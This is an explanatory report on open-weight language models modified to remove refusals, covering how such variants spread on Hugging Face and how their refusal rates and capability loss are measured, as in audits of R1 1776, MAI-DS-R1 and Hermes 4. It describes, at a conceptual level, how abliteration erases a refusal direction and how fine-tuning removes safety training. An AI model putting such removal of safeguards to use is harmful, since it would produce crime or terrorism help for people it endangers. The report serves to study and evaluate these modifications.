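# Measuring and reporting refusal removal and capability loss in modified open-weight language models

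## What modified open-weight models are and how they spread

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). What it learned in training is stored in billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the running model. Others, including Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral AI, publish the weights as files. Anyone with suitable hardware can download these open-weight models, run them offline, and alter them. The developer cannot see what people ask the models or recall copies already downloaded.

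Most developers put a chat model through safety training before release. The model learns from examples and human judgements to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and a response that declines is called a refusal. Trained models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones (over-refusal). A company that serves a closed model can add filters around it. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the trade in altered models, someone running an open-weight model at home has only the refusals trained into the weights, and those are what people remove. Base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants, may have no refusals to remove.

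In this report, the original is the developer's release, and a variant is an altered version that someone has published. Most known variants are hosted on Hugging Face, a site where more than 18 million people share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Each model there has a repository, a page containing its files and a model card, which is the uploader's description of the model. A good card lists the original, the method of alteration, the training data and any test results, but many cards leave some of this out. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of altered models in cybercrime, found this information too incomplete to classify models one by one.

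Test results on a model card usually come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which allows different models to be compared on the same test. Some benchmarks measure ability in areas such as mathematics or programming. Others measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Testing a variant requires both kinds, because an edit that removes refusals can also reduce the model's abilities.

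Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its parameters so that each takes up fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which often determines whether it fits on a laptop. Because rounding changes the parameters, a quantised copy may behave a little differently from the model it came from. A redistribution is a repackaged copy of a variant, usually quantised, with no new alteration.

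### Three kinds of alteration

The oldest route is fine-tuning, in which the maker continues training the original model on new examples. These come either from a dataset with refusals removed or from one that contains harmful material. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter and takes more computing power than methods that adjust only a small part of the model. Lin and colleagues found that 523 of the 562 models whose cards named the training method used one of these lighter methods. Because the new examples also teach style and content, a fine-tuned variant can differ from its original in many ways besides refusing less.

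Abliteration edits a model's weights directly and needs no further training. It is based on a finding from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). While a model processes text, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. The paper found that refusal depended on a single direction in that space in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. Abliteration makes the erasure permanent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported distinct directions for different categories of refusal, with some components of refusal surviving the removal of one direction.

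Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. If one of those models rarely refuses, the merged model may rarely refuse as well, while another model contributes, for example, stronger reasoning. Capability loss is harder to measure in a merged model because it has several parents, so there is no single original to compare it with.

Lin and colleagues compared fine-tuning, abliteration, merging and compression by randomly drawing twelve models of each kind and putting 55 harmful requests to each model and its parents. They counted a response as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. Fine-tuned models complied with 78% of requests, against 21% for their parents, and abliterated models with 68%, against 13%. Merged models complied with 66%, against 62%, and compressed copies with 68%, against 72%. Fine-tuning and abliteration therefore removed refusals, while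 merging and compression mostly passed on the parents' behavior. Twelve models per group, built on different parents, are too few to rank fine-tuning above abliteration. The fine-tuned and abliterated models still produced a refusal phrase in 22% and 32% of responses, respectively, contrary to the popular description of them as models that never refuse.

### Stated motives and known uses

One reason people give for wanting such models is over-refusal, which causes the most trouble in work on sensitive subjects. Lin and colleagues counted 1,390 models whose makers intended them for professional tasks such as unrestricted coding, medical advice and offensive security. Another reason is security testing. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help in catching bad actors and in cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism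 research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. The developer of a popular automation tool gave WXXI News a more political reason, objecting that a "very small set of entities" decides what a model may say.

People do misuse these models, but the extent is hard to establish because the models run on private machines. NPR's evidence is anecdotal. Users on X said they had made pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives, and a user on a cybercrime forum recommended an abliteration tool to someone who wanted to make scam calls.

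Two surveys of public software give very different estimates of the share of applications using altered models that are malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that integrate, recommend or default to an altered model, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 such applications by hand and found that 14 (about 6%) were built for malicious services and most of the rest were benign. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. 10a Labs classed the remaining 1,232 applications as "ambiguous" because their functions could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and its scheme has no benign category. The 25% figure describes how developers present their software and is weak evidence of what most users of altered models do.

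### From one variant to many copies

The 10a Labs survey, published in September 2026, is the most detailed account of how variants travel. Its team searched Hugging Face with 43 strong keywords and 12 weaker ones, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and crawled everything that 15 known prolific producers had published. That yielded 17,727 candidate repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. A language model, GPT-5, then sorted the candidates in a single pass. It threw out 30.3% as false hits and kept 12,360, made up of 3,471 variants, 8,164 compressed redistributions, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. (10a Labs calls the 3,471 "original uncensored models", meaning the first publication of an altered model and not the developer's release.)

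No human checked the sorting against a labelled sample, and 10a Labs states that it did not measure precision or recall, so nobody knows how many of the 3,471 are mistakes or how many real variants the classifier discarded. The counts are of repositories, so one set of weights that appears in three formats is counted three times.

The survey's headline ratio is about 2.4 redistributed copies per variant. A single producer's 192 variants account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each, and without that producer the ratio falls to about 1.9. The average also doesn't show how many variants nobody has copied.

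Making variants and copying them are largely separate activities. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistribute. Most producers (61%) published just one variant, while three accounts made 52% of all redistributions and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes requests from the public and runs a partly automated conversion service. A downloader who wants a variant in a convenient format is therefore quite likely to get it from someone who had no part in making it. Any test results on the maker's card describe the uncompressed model.

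10a Labs describes redistribution as the narrowest point in the chain, and its concentration in a few accounts might make enforcement easier. But the survey also argues that copies make variants durable, because removing the first upload leaves the others in place. One of the three big accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's 936 redistributions persist elsewhere, but doesn't count them. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence of durability. They found that a third of the models they had identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other hosting platforms.

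Automation sped up the release of new variants. Until November 2025, making one required some knowledge of a model's internals or of fine-tuning. Then a free tool reduced abliteration to a single command. Producers published about 89 variants a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. 10a Labs attributes 54% of new variants in early 2026 to the tool, which would be around 180 a month. The remaining 155 or so a month still exceed the earlier monthly total of 89, so output by other means appears to have grown as well. That inference is uncertain because 21% of variants carry no sign of how they were made, and some of those may come from the same tool. Deletions could also exaggerate the rise, since a crawl in 2026 misses variants withdrawn before it ran.

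Use did not follow supply closely. New GitHub applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and the rise began before the tool existed. 10a Labs links this rise to the maturing of Ollama, a program and model registry that lets people easily run quantised models locally. Of the applications surveyed, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

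Models derived from Western originals make up 57% of the identified repositories, and those from Chinese originals make up 38%. Meta's Llama is the leading Western family and Alibaba's Qwen the leading Chinese one. The most common size is 3 to 8 billion parameters, which accounts for 41% of repositories and suits consumer hardware. Published test results are therefore skewed towards small models, and a much larger model may not lose the same amount of ability from the same alteration.

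### Why the published counts differ

Published counts of altered models range from about 3,500 to 29,000, mostly because sources count different things. NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports more than 6,500 models in July with at least one of three tags that signal missing safeguards. The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. It found more than 29,000 repositories in late September 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

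| Figure | What it counts | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | Variants, without copies | January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| 8,164 | Compressed redistributions | January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| 17,727 | Search candidates before sorting | January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| 11,598 | Models judged to lack safeguards, including copies and some base models | To July 2025 | Lin and colleagues |
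| 17,104 | Candidate pool for the 11,598 | To July 2025 | Lin and colleagues |
| Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated | May 2026 | WXXI News |
| Over 6,500 | Models under any of three tags | July 2026 | Stokel-Walker |
| Over 29,000 | Repositories advertised as uncensored | Late September 2026 | CBS News |

Uploaders choose their models' tags, so a tag count misses variants whose makers left the tag off and includes redistributions that keep it. Lin and colleagues found that searching model descriptions for telltale terms correctly classified only about 74% of a labelled set. Their own method correctly classified nearly 99% because it also considered which models and datasets each model was derived from.

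The study counts 11,598 models without adequate safeguards. The larger figure, 17,104, is the pool the team searched, which includes many models with safeguards intact. The team inferred the status of most of the 11,598 from metadata. They ran refusal tests on 84, consisting of the random draws described earlier and those parent models that also lacked safeguards, and judged all 84 to be uncensored. The count is also broader than "variants that refuse less" because it includes models whose safeguards were never removed by anyone. Its most downloaded entry, at nearly 20 million downloads, is a base model from Mistral AI that never had moderation mechanisms.

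Compressed copies are the majority in both large studies, making up 66% of the repositories in the 10a Labs set and 75% of the models identified by Lin and colleagues. Any total that counts copies and variants together will overstate the number of distinct alterations, probably by a factor of about three. The same caution applies to other surveys, such as Sokhansanj's 2025 profile of 8,608 repositories.

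Tech Against Terrorism's figure of 29,000 cannot be compared directly with 10a Labs' 12,360 to measure growth. Uploads of all kinds ran at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026, and seven more months at that rate would bring the total to about 19,000. Either uploads accelerated sharply over the summer or Tech Against Terrorism counted more broadly, and a count of repositories advertised as uncensored is not enough to determine which.

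### The hosting platform's rules

Whether all this remains available depends largely on Hugging Face, whose content policy gives it wide powers. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives the terms of online platforms, quotes a clause that lets the company moderate new types of content as machine learning advances, with consent as "a core value". Another clause, in the copy that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026, requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" beforehand to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The company may remove content, disable access to it, or suspend the account.

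None of these clauses mentions the removal of refusals. On a strict reading, the duty on uploaders would still cover a great many variants, since a model altered to refuse nothing will not refuse those requests either. Practice has been much looser. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Hugging Face did not proactively restrict such models and acted only on users' reports. The "not for all audiences" tag, which they found on 16.5% of the models they had identified, is doubtful evidence of enforcement. They took it as a sign that the platform had flagged the models for violating its policy, but according to ConductAtlas, contributors can add the tag to a model card themselves, and visitors can still reach the model by clicking through a warning. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* presents the tag as a way to spare people violent or sexual content they had not asked for.

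On 3 September 2026, the chip-maker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the platform would stay open and keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". He did not mention modified models or moderation. Lilly (2026) noted in *It's Official* that the purchase still needed regulatory approval. As of 21 October 2026, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to Hugging Face's content policy, which is dated 10 April 2025.

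Pressure on Hugging Face has grown. In November Stokel-Walker reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up, and questioned whether it was following its own policy. Tech Against Terrorism has called for restrictions on distributing modified models. Hugging Face replied, as paraphrased in Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*, that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, but that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. TecnoAndroid's *AI*, an Italian news item from September 2026, describes the company's work with Base Labs and Goodfire AI to develop and publish methods for training, evaluating and monitoring the safety of open-weight models.

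## What publishers and testers report today

### Figures on model cards

Readers who want to know how well a variant works usually start with its model card, which is often the only place where the maker describes any testing. The two large surveys of altered models, by Lin and colleagues and by 10a Labs, sorted repositories by type, method and parentage, so it is unclear what share of cards report a refusal rate or a capability score. Both surveys found cards that omit even the method of alteration, and a maker who leaves that out is unlikely to have documented a test.

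When a model card does include figures, an automated abliteration tool may well have produced them, because many new variants come from such tools. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that these tools usually optimise and report the same two quantities: the number of responses that keyword matching marks as refusals, and the first-token KL divergence. The divergence measures how far the edit has shifted the model's probabilities for the first token of a response, with zero meaning no change.

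The tool searches for an edit that keeps these two quantities low, so low values on the card mainly show that the search succeeded. They are weaker evidence about prompts outside the tool's own set, and neither measures whether the variant can still solve an equation or write a working program. Keyword matching also misses some refusals and flags some responses that aren't refusals, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found both errors even on unmodified models.

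Small counts are also less precise than they look. Suppose a model card lists 3 refusals in 100 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample of the requests that matter to a user, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying refusal rate would run from about 1% to 8.5%. A variant with 5 refusals falls inside that range, so the two counts give little reason to prefer either model. Test prompts are seldom a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

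### Two versions of DeepSeek-R1

Companies publish somewhat fuller accounts. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, trained it to avoid topics that China's government treats as politically sensitive. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and Microsoft each fine-tuned the model to answer questions on those topics and released the weights. This aim is much narrower than removing all refusals. The two reports are worth reading together because both companies modified the same model and Microsoft also tested Perplexity's variant.

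Perplexity tested *R1 1776* on a multilingual set of over 1,000 prompts about sensitive subjects. Human annotators and judge models estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer, though Perplexity does not specify how it divided the labelling between them. Its model card shows the results only as charts, but *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the figures. The raters found censorship in none of the variant's responses, compared with about 85% of the original's. They also found none in the responses of GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial model with its refusals intact, and about 5% in those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A perfect score on this set therefore shows that a model discusses Chinese politics, but is little evidence of whether it refuses other requests.

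Microsoft used a larger set to test its own variant, MAI-DS-R1. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describe the set in the model's announcement as 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that DeepSeek-R1 blocks. MAI-DS-R1 successfully responded to 99.3% of them and R1 1776 to 99.1%, a difference of about seven prompts that Microsoft sensibly treats as a tie.

Microsoft reports that its variant answered 2.2 times as many prompts as the original DeepSeek-R1, which puts the original at about 45%. On Perplexity's prompts, the original gave an uncensored response only about 15% of the time. The two companies tested the same model for the same kind of refusal, but their results differ by about 30 percentage points, presumably because they chose different prompts and used different criteria to distinguish an answer from an evasion. Microsoft also describes its prompts as previously blocked, yet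 the original answered about 45% of them. Microsoft may have selected prompts by topic without checking each one, or the original may answer a prompt on one attempt and refuse it on another.

Microsoft also measured what it calls satisfaction, using a language model to score each response from 0 to 4 for how well it addressed the question. MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as Perplexity's R1 1776. Since the scale stops at 4, R1 1776 can have averaged at most about 3.1, even though it answered nearly everything. Hassan and colleagues suspect that templated responses, factual but sometimes beside the point, lowered its score. The two variants therefore differ clearly in satisfaction, although their response rates are indistinguishable. Outsiders can't check the satisfaction scores because the judge is an internal Microsoft model.

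Both companies may also have tested their variants on prompts that were in the training data. Perplexity trained on about 40,000 prompts and Microsoft on about 350,000 examples, covering the same kinds of topic as their tests. Neither company states whether it excluded the test prompts from training. If either did not, part of its near-perfect score could reflect memorised answers.

Microsoft's variant also shows why a single refusal rate can mislead. It refuses less often than the original on blocked topics, but evidently more often on some other requests. Alongside the examples on blocked topics, Microsoft trained it on 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples so that it would decline more requests of other kinds. Microsoft then ran 320 queries from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and used a publicly available classifier to look for harmful content in both the written-out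 reasoning and the final answer. The variant produced such content less than half as often as the original. In Microsoft's published examples, it declines to reproduce the lyrics of a pop song, which the original and R1 1776 both attempt.

Both companies claim that their variant kept the original's reasoning ability. Perplexity compared the two models on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), DROP (reading comprehension), MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (both competition mathematics), and some unidentified internal tests. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, scores differed by a few tenths of a percent except on AIME 2024, where the variant scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%. That test has 30 problems, so the difference is about a third of one problem. Perplexity concluded from these results that its change had "no impact" on core reasoning.

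Microsoft's results cast doubt on that conclusion. On the model card for *MAI-DS-R1*, the company reports a "significant regression" by R1 1776 on a Chinese-language test of grade-school mathematics. Perplexity's four named benchmarks are all in English, so they could not have detected it. Microsoft had its own variant to promote and gives the result only in a chart, but the finding is plausible for a model that Perplexity retrained on material about China. The result is a good reason to ask which languages a capability test covered.

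In the written summary on its model card, Microsoft states that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples", but 99.3% is the share the model did not block. The error is clear from the metric's definition higher on the card and from Microsoft's announcement. Someone who copied the summary, however, would report one of the least restrictive models on this test as the most restrictive.

### Hermes 4 and RefusalBench

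*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes three general-purpose models trained by Nous Research, with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The smallest is based on Alibaba's Qwen3 and the other two on Meta's Llama 3.1. Nous Research calls the models "neutrally-aligned" and measured their refusals with its own benchmark, RefusalBench.

The team built it by identifying 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and writing 166 prompts by hand to cover them. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 labels each response as a refusal or not, and the published score is the average of five runs. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories (harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm), where a model earns credit for refusing.

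The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it did not. Grok 4 had the second-highest score, 51.3. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7, GPT-5 11.3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b 4.8. GPT-4o, which censored nothing on Perplexity's political prompts, scored 17.7.

Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give refusal rates, because of the three reversed categories. If the 166 prompts were spread evenly over the 32 categories, about 16 would fall in the reversed ones, and a model that refused nothing would score about 91. Two models could also reach the same total if one answered more ordinary prompts and the other refused more of the dangerous ones. Separate scores for the two groups of prompts would distinguish these cases.

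The reasoning setting matters as much as the choice of model. The 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 scored 74.3 with reasoning on and 39.9 with it off, using the same weights. A refusal score for a reasoning model therefore means little unless the publisher states which mode it used.

Averaging five runs reduces the effect of randomness in a model's responses, but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. With 166 prompts, a rough estimate of the margin of error on a score near 57 is as much as 7.5 points either way, and Hermes 4 leads Grok 4 by only 5.8 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would be more precise because both were tested on the same prompts, but this can't be done from the published averages alone.

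Another benchmark has the same name as Nous Research's, but their scores are unrelated. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they have been given are flawed or insufficient, so refusing is often the right response.

For capability, Nous Research reported far more than Perplexity or Microsoft did. Its tables cover mathematics, science, programming, knowledge, instruction following, reading and writing, in both modes for its own models. The smallest model is the only one that appears there beside a version of the model it came from. Some of the results, with reasoning on:

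| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 14B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench (higher means fewer refusals) | 74.3 | 42.2 | +32.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.1 | 84.7 | −0.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.2 | 62.0 | −1.8 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning over stories) | 66.8 | 66.2 | +0.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 74.8 | 91.6 | −16.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 | −18.7 |
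| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.4 | 77.5 | −22.1 |

The right-hand column probably doesn't show how much capability was lost by removing refusals. Teknium and colleagues say in one place that they started from Qwen3 14B-base, which had not yet been through Alibaba's assistant training. If so, Hermes 4 and the Qwen3 14B in the table were trained separately from the same base model, and the column compares two companies' entire training programmes. Changes unrelated to refusal also moved these scores a great deal. An early version of Hermes 4 14B scored 28.6 on LiveCodeBench because it often reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning. A second round of training taught it to stop in time, and the score rose to 42.5.

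The capability tables for the 70B and 405B models don't include Llama 3.1, so a reader can compare the largest model with Llama on refusals but not on capability.

This report stands apart because others can check it. Nous Research states the software version, the sampling settings and the number of attempts per problem (64 for each AIME question), and has published every response it collected during evaluation. Anyone who distrusts Sonnet 4 as a judge can relabel those responses without paying to run a 405-billion-parameter model.

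### A refusal rate without a test

Company figures also circulate without any of this detail. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that commissioned a variant of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from an established producer and then reported a "censorship refusal rate" of 2.2%. 10a Labs repeats the figure without describing the prompts or identifying who or what labelled the responses.

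The claimed 2.2% refusal rate could be one refusal in 45 prompts or 22 in 1,000, which would be much stronger evidence. The kind of prompt matters even more. In the two companies' tests, GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial model, refused almost none of the prompts in one set and most of those in the other. Readers can't rank the 2.2% against any other figure in this section without knowing which test produced it.

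The 2.2% figure may nonetheless have spread widely. 10a Labs counted 73 redistributions of the variant on Hugging Face, in several compressed formats for which the figure may not hold.

### The Uncensored General Intelligence leaderboard

Leaderboards put many models through the same test, which makers' own reports rarely do. The Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard, run by the Hugging Face user DontPlanToEnd, tests models on subjects they commonly refuse to discuss. Its documentation describes roughly 65 questions and tasks in five areas: activities that people generally frown upon, internet knowledge, statistics on uncomfortable topics, offensive stories and jokes, and political or social controversy. The main score is the average across the five areas.

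A model loses points both for refusing a factual question and for answering it incorrectly, so a low score could reflect either. Two further scores, each out of 10, are meant to separate these causes. The willingness score uses a smaller group of questions to measure how far a tester can push a model before it refuses, departs from its instructions or adds an ethical disclaimer. The intelligence score averages results on the questions where performance rises most consistently with model size.

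The leaderboard does not fully separate intelligence from willingness to answer. In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, a discussion on the leaderboard's page, Animus777 asked whether a high place meant that a model was smarter or only less censored. The reply was that nearly all of the questions concern censored subjects, which makes it hard to measure raw intelligence without refusals affecting the result. A modified model could therefore raise its intelligence score by answering questions that the original knew the answers to but refused, and this gain could hide a real loss of capability.

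The maintainer keeps the questions private so that nobody can train a model on them to inflate its ranking. This is a reasonable defence that published benchmarks lack, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether the questions are fair or rerun the test.

Two other choices make the scores hard to compare with a model card. For the main tests, the maintainer instructs every model to answer whatever it is asked, even if the question is immoral or illegal, so that no model loses points because the tester's intent was unstated. The instruction makes most models more compliant, but it makes a few refuse more. The maintainer also tests 4-bit quantised copies, because most people run those and they cost less to test. The scores therefore describe a compressed model that has been told to comply, while a model card may describe the full-precision model without that instruction.

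The scoring may have changed since that documentation was written. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the maintainer proposed replacing manual prompting with automated testing, dropping multiple-choice questions and adding more questions unrelated to censorship. The maintainer also planned to test willingness with and without the instruction to comply, which would show how much of a model's score depends on that instruction.

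DontPlanToEnd updated the leaderboard around the end of May 2026, and users were submitting newly released models for testing that month.

### What the Open LLM Leaderboard used to provide

Hugging Face once ran a leaderboard that measured the capabilities of open models but did not test refusals. As a neutral party, it ran the same public benchmarks with the same software on any model it accepted, so readers could compare the scores of an original model and a modified version. Fourrier, who leads the company's evaluation work, says the leaderboard evaluated 11,000 models over two years. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article about its move to harder benchmarks, reports two million visitors in a year.

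The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, when burtenshaw announced in a post on Hugging Face that it was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended a list of community leaderboards. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, which was still online in April 2026, keeps results from the first version, but they stop in mid-2024. The tool that automated abliteration came out eight months after the closure, and the number of models that needed checking then multiplied. The leaderboard never listed any of the variants made with that tool.

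On the page of its evaluation team, *OpenEvals*, Hugging Face still offers a free evaluation program, lighteval, and encourages others to build leaderboards. Nous Research used lighteval for many of its Hermes 4 results. But a maker who runs lighteval chooses the settings and which results to publish, and may not test the original model.

### Current practice compared

The table compares these reports. "Not stated" means that the publisher's account, or the second-hand account of it, has no information on the point.

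| Report | Refusal prompts | Labelling | Capability tests | Uncertainty | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from automated tools, as Young describes them | The tool's own test set | Keyword matching | None; first-token KL divergence instead | Not stated | Possible if the card gives the tool's version, settings and prompts |
| R1 1776, from Perplexity | Over 1,000, multilingual, on politically sensitive topics | Human annotators and judge models, in an unspecified mix | Four named public benchmarks and unnamed internal ones, against the original | Not stated | Weights public; no test prompts or judge instructions on the card |
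| MAI-DS-R1, from Microsoft | 3,300 in 11 languages on blocked topics; 320 from HarmBench | Internal judge model for satisfaction; public classifier for harmful content; not stated for response rate | Public benchmarks, against the original and R1 1776 | Not stated | Weights public; HarmBench part repeatable in principle; satisfaction judge internal |
| Hermes 4, from Teknium and colleagues | 166 handwritten, in 32 categories, three of them scored in reverse | Sonnet 4 as judge model | Broad set in both modes; close relative of the original for the 14B model only | Average of five runs; no margin of error | Weights, settings and all collected responses public |
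| Commissioned commercial variant, as 10a Labs reports it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None from the figure alone |
| UGI leaderboard, run by DontPlanToEnd | About 65 questions and tasks, before the planned revamp | Scored by the maintainer for willingness and accuracy | Only through questions on censored subjects | Not stated | None for outsiders, since the questions are private |
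| Open LLM Leaderboard, closed in March 2025 | None | Not applicable | Same public benchmarks for every model | Not stated | Public benchmarks; first-version results archived |

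## Identifying the model under test

A model's name is not enough to identify what a tester ran, because the model's responses depend on its weights, the configuration files stored with them, the numerical precision, the text that software adds around each prompt, and the rules for choosing tokens and stopping. If any of these besides the weights differs between an original model and its variant, the difference in their scores does not measure the effect of the alteration alone. Such differences are easy to miss because the model usually still produces fluent text.

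### Weights and configuration files

Developers often publish a base model and an instruction-tuned chat model under nearly the same name. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that base models refused 10–31% of harmful requests and instruction-tuned models 37–75%. Anyone who compares a modified chat model with the base model, rather than with the original chat model, will therefore underestimate how many refusals the modification removed.

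The files behind a name can also change. Hugging Face keeps every change to a repository as a separate revision with its own identifier, so a tester who downloads "the latest version" twice may test two different models. Young recorded the revision of each original and a hash of the files tested. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. Mistral's own repository for Mistral Small 3.2 lacked files that the abliteration tool needed, so Young used a third party's copy after confirming by hash that its ten weight files were identical to the official ones. The copy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, has a known defect that affected 3 of the study's 33,165 prompts. Young ran the original and its variants with the same tokenizer, so the defect should barely affect the comparison.

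Hashes can miss copies, however. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), which tested quantised models in public registries, traced one file in Ollama's library to three uploads on Hugging Face. Two were identical byte for byte. The third held the same weights in a file with a different hash, and only comparing the tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) revealed the match. Treating all four files as independent conversions would have counted the same model four times.

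Saving an altered model can introduce changes beyond the intended edits. Young's methods section describes each exported variant as differing from its original only in the edited parts, but a chart caption notes an exception. The Qwen3.5-4B variants lack 15 of the original's tensors and store another 48 at 16 bits instead of 32. These differences shift the model's probabilities even without the edits, so they account for part of the divergence that Young reports for these variants. Exporting the unedited original and measuring its divergence in the same way would show how large that part is.

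A missing line in a configuration file had a much larger effect. When Young exported five variants of Gemma 2 27B, the software dropped the setting that selects how the model computes attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. The default method ignores a limit that Gemma 2 places on some of the values involved. In a first check of the exports, the first-token KL divergence from the original was 0.40–0.49. Restoring the line, without changing the weights, lowered it to 0.07–0.11 and raised one variant's keyword refusals on 100 prompts from 52 to 74. The study's main results were unaffected because they came from vLLM, a program for running models that reads the limit from a different setting. Anyone who loaded the published files in the ordinary way before Young fixed them would have run a noticeably different model.

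Publishing the recipe for a variant also doesn't remove the need to identify the files. Young rescored 46 exports, and 37 came within two refusals (out of 100) of the count recorded during the search. The largest discrepancies came from an optimisation-based method that has to refit its edit at export. Young rebuilt four of that method's exports on a different type of graphics processor, and each one's refusal count changed by five to nine.

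### Templates, system prompts and reasoning modes

A chat template is the text format that marks where the instructions, the user's message and the model's answer begin. A chat model learns one such format in training and can fail badly with another. Patodiya tested two quantised files of a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model that came without a template, so the software fell back on a generic one. The files solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks with the generic template, and 98 and 101 with the model's own. If these had been abliterated variants, a tester could easily have blamed the edit for the low scores.

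A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. It can change refusals directly, as the UGI leaderboard's instruction to answer everything does. Some templates, such as Gemma 2's, have no place for a system prompt, and Young's software put the instruction in the user's message instead. A card that gives the wording of the system prompt should therefore also give its position.

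Reasoning mode can also change a refusal score substantially, as it did for Hermes 4. Young turned reasoning off for every model, although the templates of two of the original Qwen models open a reasoning block by default. This makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't show how variants of those models behave when they reason first.

### An audit of two abliterated models

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) checked these conditions unusually thoroughly. It tested whether abliteration changes a model's judgement on a task that never provokes a refusal. Google's Gemma 4 26B, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and an abliterated variant of each acted as research director at a simulated investment fund. Each model received the same analysts' briefs and debate about a stock, then bet on whether it would rise or fall. Each decision was sampled five times, so 60 Warsaw-listed stocks over 18 weeks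 gave 5,400 bets per model.

Fafuła tried to make the weights the only difference within each pair. Both variants came from the same maker, and all four models ran at 16 bits, as published, with the same prompt, software and sampling settings. Fafuła then hashed every weight file, configuration file, tokenizer and template, compared the files within each pair, and checked how many input tokens the software had logged for each request. The Qwen variant's template differed from the original's but produced the same text, and the token counts matched for all 1,080 combinations of stock and week.

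The Gemma variant failed the check. Its maker had shipped an older template that mishandled the system prompt, wrapping the instructions in programming notation and turning line breaks into visible characters. Fafuła discarded all of that variant's results and reran it with the original model's template. In the clean data, the variants bet on a rise more often than their originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The increase was smaller in the discarded Gemma run, so the faulty template seems to have hidden part of the effect.

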